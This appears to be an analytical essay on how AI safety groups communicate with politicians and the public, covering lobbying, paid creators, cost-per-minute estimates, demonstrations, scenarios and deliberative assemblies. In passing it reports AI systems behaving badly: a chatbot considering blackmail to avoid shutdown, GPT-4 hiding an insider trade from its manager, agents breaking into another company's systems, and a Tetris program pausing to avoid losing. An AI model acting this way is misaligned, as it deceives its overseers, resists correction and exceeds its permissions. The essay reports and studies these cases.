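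Politicians lose few votes by doing what organized groups and officials want on issues that voters rank low. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper called this "quiet politics" in a 2011 book about corporate takeovers. He argued that business usually wins on such issues because it has expertise and keeps paying attention after others stop, but loses much of this advantage once the public starts to care.

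In Britain, lgonza and a co-author reviewed official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1, and Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, while everyone outside industry had 28. Meetings don't prove influence, and ControlAI was mostly trying to meet ordinary MPs rather than ministers. But the figures help explain why the government declined to introduce a bill even though 125 lawmakers signed a statement calling for regulation.

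In the United States, the industry has also spent money on elections. When the super PAC Leading the Future launched in 2025, its backers, including Andreessen's firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised more than $100 million, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. They modeled it on the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, whose advertisements mostly attacked or praised candidates without mentioning cryptocurrency. Such a campaign can work by making legislators worry that supporting a strict AI law will bring well-funded attacks on them over other issues, even if it persuades no one about AI.

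The usual conclusion is that AI safety groups need a mass movement, because more public attention would weaken the industry's advantage. The Friends of the Earth climate campaign is a good example of such a movement, though it had more than 100 staff and a public that already accepted climate change as a problem. It persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and Britain passed its Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign's launch.

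The same theory also supports the opposite conclusion, because if a few organized people decide quiet issues, advocates for AI safety can be among them. ControlAI's supporters in Britain sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, but these directly produced only about five to ten of its 125 signatories. Nearly all the others signed after ControlAI's staff contacted and briefed them. ControlAI still gives constituents' messages part of the credit on its home page, perhaps to encourage people to send more.

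Public attention can also turn an issue into a fight between the parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines what could split the parties on AI policy, which seemed bipartisan early on. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The debates date from 2019 to 2022, and the survey reached under 2% of state legislators, so the study is weak evidence about the politics of extinction risk. But a campaign that needs votes from both parties could lose some of them if AI becomes one party's issue.

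A movement also can't choose which part of AI the public notices. *Bottom Up?*, an analysis of more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, found that state legislators responded to national debates but also engaged with local concerns and regional media. Greater attention to AI could therefore lead legislators to pass many laws about data centers before they pass any about losing control of AI.

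The choice between quiet work and a mass campaign probably depends on what advocates want. Quiet work has produced reporting rules in California that companies could accept. A ban on superintelligence would cost the industry far more, so companies would fight it much harder, and the support of a few dozen MPs would not be enough to pass it.

### What to put in front of an official

García Martínez's advice on briefings is mostly about making the argument easy to repeat. MPs who support a campaign have to explain why to colleagues and constituents, and they can't do that if they only half remember the argument. She uses short lines such as "AI is grown, not built", and she avoids terms like "AGI" and "frontier systems" or explains them first.

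Time with legislators is also short. Researchers at Evidence Week, where scientists brief members of the British Parliament, found that some visitors arrived late, some never came and others turned up after registering at the last minute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament*. A briefing should still make sense to someone who hears only the first five minutes.

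A specific request gives officials something they can do and shows the advocate whether a friendly meeting achieved anything. García Martínez warns that politicians are too polite to say a briefing wasted their time, so she judges a meeting by whether they sign, introduce her to a colleague or offer to host an event.

She says much less about uncertainty, and ControlAI's statement expresses none. Yet an official who repeats a confident forecast takes the blame if it proves wrong, and may not listen to the same expert again. The AI Security Institute's (2026) briefing to Burnham was only four pages long, but it covered what nobody knows, and that uncertainty is what makes it alarming. The institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could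 outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Here is an invented note to an MP that tries to follow this advice:

> Please propose a law requiring AI companies to tell the AI Security Institute within 15 days if a model escapes their control, meaning it does something serious its developers had tried to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. We don't know how often this happens, because companies don't have to report it. Some experts fear that a more capable system could eventually cause human extinction this way, and others think that very unlikely. Reports would give you better evidence about who is right.

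An MP could read this note in under a minute and repeat it from memory. It mentions extinction, but the request makes sense whether or not the MP believes in that risk. ControlAI might object that an MP who gets this law passed will feel that the problem is solved. That is a real risk, and anyone writing a second note to ask for more would have to address it, preferably by using findings from the first reports.

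## Methods for reaching beyond specialists

An MP who is confused by a briefing can ask a question, but most people never attend one, and someone confused by an online video will probably scroll on. To reach the public, AI safety groups have tried plain-language guides, paid creators, live demonstrations and stories about the future. Governments and companies have also invited ordinary people to deliberate. The organizers usually know how many people they reached, but they know much less about what those people thought a month later.

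### Plain-language advice in practice

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* is a free guide to talking about the subject in conversation. It recommends starting with a value the listener already holds, avoiding specialist terms and pointing to real incidents. It also advises speakers to explain how they came to worry, listen to the other person's worries, and offer some hope. These conversations mostly reach the friends and colleagues of people who are already concerned.

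A text from Wilson's pilot study shows what this would change. The text opens by defining AI as a "rational agent" and goes on to explain generality, utility functions and "convergent instrumental goals". Only then does it reach its main example, an AI designing a nuclear power plant that tries to avoid being switched off because it couldn't finish the job. Someone following the guide might say this instead:

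Specialists can introduce AI risk to a general audience through a familiar concern, such as being unable to switch off a machine, and a concrete example. A program trained to avoid losing at Tetris paused the game just before it would have lost and left it paused. That was harmless, but a much more capable system asked to design a power plant might try to stop people from switching it off, because that would prevent it from finishing. Speakers who once dismissed this worry can explain that the Tetris example changed their minds, while admitting that they don't know how likely the power plant scenario is. They can then suggest requiring companies to prove they can shut a system down before selling it, and ask whether listeners share this worry or have a different one about AI.

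This version reaches the danger much sooner, but it leaves out the general argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. The speaker will need that argument if the listener replies that power plant software should simply have an off switch.

The guide's plain replacements for technical terms also change their meaning slightly. It suggests "human extinction" for "existential risk", which leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. It replaces "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control", but a dictator's AI could be under human control and still be terrible for everyone else.

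The advice to listen is sensible, but the guide then reinterprets what people say. It suggests that worries about unemployment are often worries about losing control over one's life, but a worried truck driver may just want to keep driving a truck. The hopeful part is also out of date, because it mentions the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed and refocused in 2025.

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research non-profit Palisade Research, opens with the danger rather than with shared values. He practiced on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, telling them "I think we might all die", and found that they usually wanted to hear more, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). He favors avoiding jargon, as the guide recommends, and this has some experimental support, but the evidence for either way of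 opening is mostly personal experience. Of the four texts Wilson tested, the one on instrumental goals raised concern the least, but only 25 people read each text, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Paying and training creators

The Frame Fellowship in San Francisco trains people who already make online videos to cover AI risk. It provides flights, housing, meals, a stipend and advice from established creators, according to *The Frame Fellowship*. For its first program, from January to March 2026, it chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants. Over eight weeks, 60% of their content had to be about AI's effects on society, such as automation or catastrophe.

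In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the organizers called the first round a success and reported more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views. That is about 27,000 views per piece, although a few popular pieces may account for most of them. The total may also include views of the fellows' videos on other topics. According to *Meet the Fellows*, a second group took part in a ten-week program that ended on 15 November.

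The program reaches people the field usually misses. Janet Oganah, a fellow who was born in Kenya and has lived mostly in London, told the Inquirer that about 70% of her audience are women. She mainly discusses AI through work and jobs. Seven of the dozen or so fellows were women, a much larger share than in the field's technical roles.

A campaign can also pay a creator for a single video. ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. Green leans toward thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us". His viewers may trust him more because he isn't a campaigner, but some will take the episode as his own opinion unless he tells them otherwise.

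The Future of Life Institute also supports creators through its Digital Media Accelerator. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

Creators have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the Inquirer that one of his videos flopped at first. It covered an Anthropic simulation in which a chatbot considered blackmail to stay switched on. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video then got 10 million views. The detail was real, but a title that makes an extreme simulation result sound typical could damage the credibility of everyone who gives similar warnings.

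Funders also have to decide how much to influence what creators say. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that the organizers of another creator program tried hard to convince fellows that they didn't have to post about AI at all. One of them said, "It's really hard to run a fellowship that's not an indoctrination camp". Their approach should produce more sincere videos than Frame's 60% rule, but a funder who wants videos about AI might get very few.

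### The October campaign

In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety hired Rochelle Nadhiri, a former Robinhood and Meta executive, to lead its public engagement (Center for AI Safety, 2026). In early October it launched three initiatives aimed at creators, the music industry and others (Center for AI Safety, 2026). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) introduced the Team Human campaign and a free online course on AI safety.

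Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks visitors to sign a two-sentence statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The page begins with fake content, scams, and artists competing with copies of themselves, and works up to human extinction. Visitors give a postal code so the campaign can send their signature to their representative, and the center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The signatures give the campaign a result it can count, which most videos lack.

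The creators who signed have more than 300 million subscribers between them, but many people subscribe to several of these channels and are counted more than once. The science YouTuber Mark Rober alone accounts for 83 million, and some of the other channels are popular with children too young to vote.

The creators signed for different reasons. Joseph's Machines cited the attack on Hugging Face, Lindsay Nikole the environment, and Jenny Hoyos misinformation. They could still agree because the campaign, like PauseAI, makes only one demand. But a creator whose main concern is misinformation may lose interest if governments deal with misinformation and ignore the demand for a slowdown.

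### What a minute of attention costs

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to compare YouTube channels by how much useful attention each produced per dollar. They began with the minutes people spent watching, then multiplied by three judgments about quality:

views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The audience score is 1 for a random person and higher for someone more influential. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys something important, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. The message score runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the video's message matches what the scorer wants people to hear.

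If a hypothetical 10-minute video gets 300,000 views and people watch a third of it on average, the total is a million viewer-minutes. At a cost of $20,000, that is 50 minutes per dollar. Multiplying by an audience score of 4, a fidelity score of 0.5 and a message score of 1 gives 100 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen counted creators' unpaid time as a cost and subtracted the creators' income from advertising and sponsors.

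They estimated that good AI safety channels produce around 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and compared this with other ways of buying attention. The table shows these estimates alongside a rough calculation for Miles's channel, based on their estimates of its costs ($1 million) and viewing time (31.6 million viewer-minutes).

| Way of buying attention | Minutes per dollar | After quality adjustment |
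|---|---|---|
| Paying people the global average wage to watch | 10 | – |
| Promoting a video on YouTube | 8 | – |
| Super Bowl advertisement | 8 | 24 |
| Miles's channel | 32 | about 380 |
| Good AI safety channels | – | 150–300 |

Before any adjustment, Miles's channel is about three to four times as cost-effective as paying people or buying advertisements, a good but not astonishing result. The comparison also excludes the cost of making a video to advertise. The rest of Miles's advantage comes from a quality score of about 12. Abramovitch had asked around 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. These are good reasons to value the channel, but the people Abramovitch asked apparently already knew the field.

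The estimates also depend heavily on disputed data. One creator said his short videos should have scored 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, not 18. He said the ranking had undercounted his viewer-minutes by a factor of ten and put his costs at $24,000 instead of $8,000. Abramovitch replied that the cost should be $26,000 to account for the creator's unpaid work. Using the creator's viewing figures and Abramovitch's cost estimate gives about 120, nearly seven times the original score.

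Fundraisers soon cited such estimates. In *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, Mox told potential applicants that a dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes, and called this "attention arbitrage". In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors finance small projects, Akshyae Singh projected that 100 creators could produce 11 to 14 million views for $55,000, or about $4 to $5 per thousand. Those views would be cheap, though a view can last only a few seconds.

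Even if measured accurately, viewer-minutes would be a weak proxy for changed views. The formula counts a minute watched by a skeptic who is persuaded the same as a minute watched by one who is bored. If the viewer was already convinced, the video may have changed nothing. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to make people act. They cover only the early part of the path that Lucia, commenting on the original estimates, suggested tracing, which runs from money and time to a finished video, then to viewers, and finally to some change in the world.

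A funder could still use cost per minute to reject channels that are very poor value. If a channel costs more per minute than an advertisement, it needs some other advantage, such as an unusually influential audience. But to choose between two decent channels, the funder would need to know what viewers did after watching.

### Unions, churches and professional bodies

Working through an organization people already belong to takes longer than paying a creator. Campaigners have to find out what its members worry about, agree on a demand, and then help its staff or members explain it. Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the main American union federation. The federation's unions have around 15 million members, but the institute's signature doesn't mean many of them have read the text.

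In September 2026, Humanity AI, an initiative led by ten philanthropies, was inviting applications for $10 million in grants to American groups of workers, artists, students and educators who would be "setting the agenda, not just informing it". This partly addresses the critics' complaint that specialists choose the topic, but it also means that possibly none of the money will go to work on extinction. The grants are too recent to have produced results.

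Nurses show both the appeal and the limits of trusted messengers. Americans have rated nursing the most honest profession in Gallup polls for more than 20 years. A nurse who has seen a hospital's AI system miss a case of sepsis can describe that harm better than an AI researcher can. But patients who trust her about sepsis have little reason to trust her about superintelligence, and she may not want to discuss it. A nurses' association could give its members accurate answers to likely questions and the name of a specialist to call when a question is beyond their knowledge.

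### Showing officials what AI can do

A demonstration lets officials see for themselves some of what experts would otherwise have to explain. In 2023 the biochemist Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, took a box of test tubes to a meeting with White House officials to show how a chatbot could guide someone toward the ingredients for a biological weapon. President Biden's executive order on AI that October included measures to improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The demonstration may have influenced those measures, given its timing and audience, but biosecurity experts had wanted better screening for years. Nobody can tell how much it contributed without more evidence from inside the government.

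Apollo Research gave a different kind of demonstration around the Bletchley Park summit that November, with GPT-4 acting as a stock trader in a simulation. The model traded on an illegal inside tip, then hid its real reason from its manager. The demonstration made deception by an AI system much easier to picture. But the researchers had deliberately put the model under pressure, and viewers can't tell from a single run how often it behaves this way.

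An organization planning a demonstration should choose something related to the official's job and let the official type some of the input, so that the demonstration doesn't look like a trick. The organization should also say how often the result occurs and what was set up in advance. CivAI, a non-profit that signed the declaration, builds interactive demonstrations of this kind, such as one showing how easily AI can fake a person's image. The main expense is staff time, which is ongoing because demonstrations soon look unimpressive and need updating.

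Demonstrations work best for dangers that already exist on a small scale. Nobody can demonstrate a superintelligence taking over, so campaigners have to use stories to help people imagine it.

### Telling a story about the future

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, is the best-known scenario of this kind. Its writers ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 readers. They then described, almost month by month, how AI might speed up its own development. In one of the story's two endings, the companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other they slow down in time to keep control.

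That May, Vice President J.D. Vance told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Millions of people have also watched a video about it by 80,000 Hours. The video cost about $126,000, roughly 60% of it for staff time, according to figures that Abramovitch and Chen collected.

Those are measures of attention, but the evidence that stories persuade people is thinner. A story about gradually losing control to AI had the largest effect in Wilson's pilot, but differences as large as those between his four texts would appear by chance about 18% of the time even if all four worked equally well. The pilot also relied on participants' own judgments of how much they had changed. Tabi Ward's experiment with vivid stories provides better evidence, though it found only a slight advantage. Spartz has also moved toward stories about AI takeovers, because he thinks they evoke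 "the most primal caveman emotion".

Adding detail to a story can also make it feel more probable, even though each detail makes it less probable, because all the details have to come true together. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States was to break off relations with the Soviet Union. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher estimate, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

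Readers of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake, or the opposite one of dismissing the whole danger when a predicted event doesn't happen on time. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo himself thought 2028 was more likely. A writer can reduce both problems by giving several scenarios, putting a rough probability on each, and saying which parts of the argument don't depend on the date.

### Asking a cross-section of the public

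Deliberation differs from the other methods because organizers aren't supposed to know in advance what participants will conclude. They choose participants by lottery, adjust the selection to resemble the population, give everyone balanced information, and let them question experts and talk in small groups. Organizers of a deliberative poll survey participants before and after this process, while participants in a citizens' assembly usually write recommendations.

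In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, sought public advice on false information and scams, including advertisements that used AI to fake celebrities' faces. It sent text messages to about 200,000 random phone numbers and chose around 450 of the volunteers to match the population. The participants met online in groups of about ten, using a platform from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

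In July, Taiwan passed a law requiring large platforms to verify advertisers and making them liable for some losses from scams they failed to remove. Participants had supported similar measures. Tang credits the assembly with helping to shape the law, and the short gap between the two makes that believable. But Taiwan had already tightened the rules for online investment advertisements in 2023, so the government was moving in this direction anyway.

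A forum sponsored by Meta provides better evidence about how opinions change. In October 2023, the same Stanford laboratory brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. It surveyed participants before and after, and compared them with people who hadn't taken part. The results, published in April 2024, showed that participants became somewhat more favorable to AI. They were also fairly willing to let chatbots remember past conversations or seem human, as long as users knew about it.

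Meta chose the topic and made no binding promise to follow the results. It asked participants how a chatbot should behave, but not whether the company should build more powerful ones. Researchers who argue that the public should help set the agenda would see that as the main flaw.

Neither exercise was about extinction, so they don't show what people would conclude after hearing from both MIRI and its critics. But learning about AI made participants in Meta's forum like it more, which should worry anyone who hopes to use deliberation to persuade people of its risks. An assembly also reaches few people directly. National assemblies that meet in person can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is hard to justify unless a government has agreed in advance to respond.

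### Should AI have its own Climate Outreach?

Creators, nurses and assembly organizers all need to know what different people already think. A communications specialist with more than ten years' experience of climate work has proposed an organization to find this out, modeled on the British charity Climate Outreach. Climate Outreach divides the British public into seven groups by their values, studies whom each group trusts, and shares the results for free, along with a toolkit and training. Its original study surveyed 10,385 people. Because it avoids taking political sides, organizations that would never take advice from a campaign group can use its work.

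The AI version would start small, by asking the same seven groups about AI and whom they trust on the subject, and testing messages on each group. It would also use an existing AI survey of 3,513 British residents, if its researchers agreed. The proposal's most original part is training doctors, scientists and religious leaders to talk to people who aren't looking for information about AI.

Other groups already do some of this. Seismic tests messages, and the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations, plans campaigns based on messages "proven to move people from concern to action". But both are trying to change AI policy, so a local council might reasonably refuse to use their materials and still accept research from a neutral charity.

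Readers of the proposal questioned the comparison with climate change. One asked whether a lack of public engagement is what holds AI safety back, and suggested serving policymakers and professional groups first. He also thought an AI body might need a quite different audience and a different way of showing its neutrality. The author accepted both points, and expects any changes in opinion to be modest.

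Neutrality seems the hardest problem to solve. Climate Outreach can take its facts from an international panel of scientists who agree that people are warming the planet. AI researchers agree much less about the risk of extinction, so a neutral body, like the organizers of an assembly, would have to decide how much weight to give each side. It could avoid the decision by covering only present harms, but then it wouldn't help with the danger most AI safety groups care about.

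AI also changes faster. People's values may last for years, but a message tested before the attack on Hugging Face could perform quite differently afterwards. The organization would need to run small tests often instead of relying on one large survey. This supports starting with a cheap pilot and publishing failed tests as well as successful ones.

### A test that a small organization could afford

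Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 online participants, or about $1.57 each. His study had no control group and no follow-up, but adding both would still be affordable. Suppose a group has made a 10-minute video about losing control of AI and wants to know whether it works:

1. Before collecting any data, write down the main question, such as whether viewers are more concerned about AI four weeks later. Post the plan publicly.
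2. Recruit 640 adults online and ask them a few questions about several public issues, including AI. Randomly assign half to watch the video and half to watch an unrelated one of the same length.
3. Straight afterwards, ask everyone to rate their concern about AI and explain in their own words how it could cause serious harm.
4. Four weeks later, invite everyone back for a short survey on public issues. Ask the same questions, have them rank AI against other issues, and offer a link for contacting their representative.
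5. Have someone outside the organization grade the explanations without knowing who watched which video.
6. Compare the two groups, report how many people dropped out of each, and publish the result whatever it is.

The number of participants comes from a common rule of thumb. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, a study needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. For a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is fairly small, that is:

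16 / 0.25² = 256

If 80% of participants return after four weeks, the study has to start with 320 per group. At about $4 per participant for the first session and $1 for the follow-up, both including the recruitment website's fees, the total would be around $3,100. The study could also detect a rise from 20% to about 31% in the share of people who can explain the danger. It would be too small to detect an effect on rare actions such as writing to a politician, so a null result for those would mean little.

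The result could replace viewer-minutes with a more useful measure, the cost per additional person who can explain the danger. If the video cost $50,000 to make and promote, 100,000 people watched all of it, and the test found that an extra 10% could explain the danger a month later, that would be 10,000 people at $5 each. The real number of people would probably be lower, because paid participants watch more closely than ordinary viewers.

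The same approach works offline. A union that plans to hold AI workshops at 20 branches could draw lots to decide which ten go first. A month after those workshops, and before the other ten branches have theirs, it could survey members at all 20. With 20 branches, the union could detect only a large effect, because members of the same branch influence each other. But it would have to hold some workshops before others anyway, so the comparison would cost little more than the surveys.
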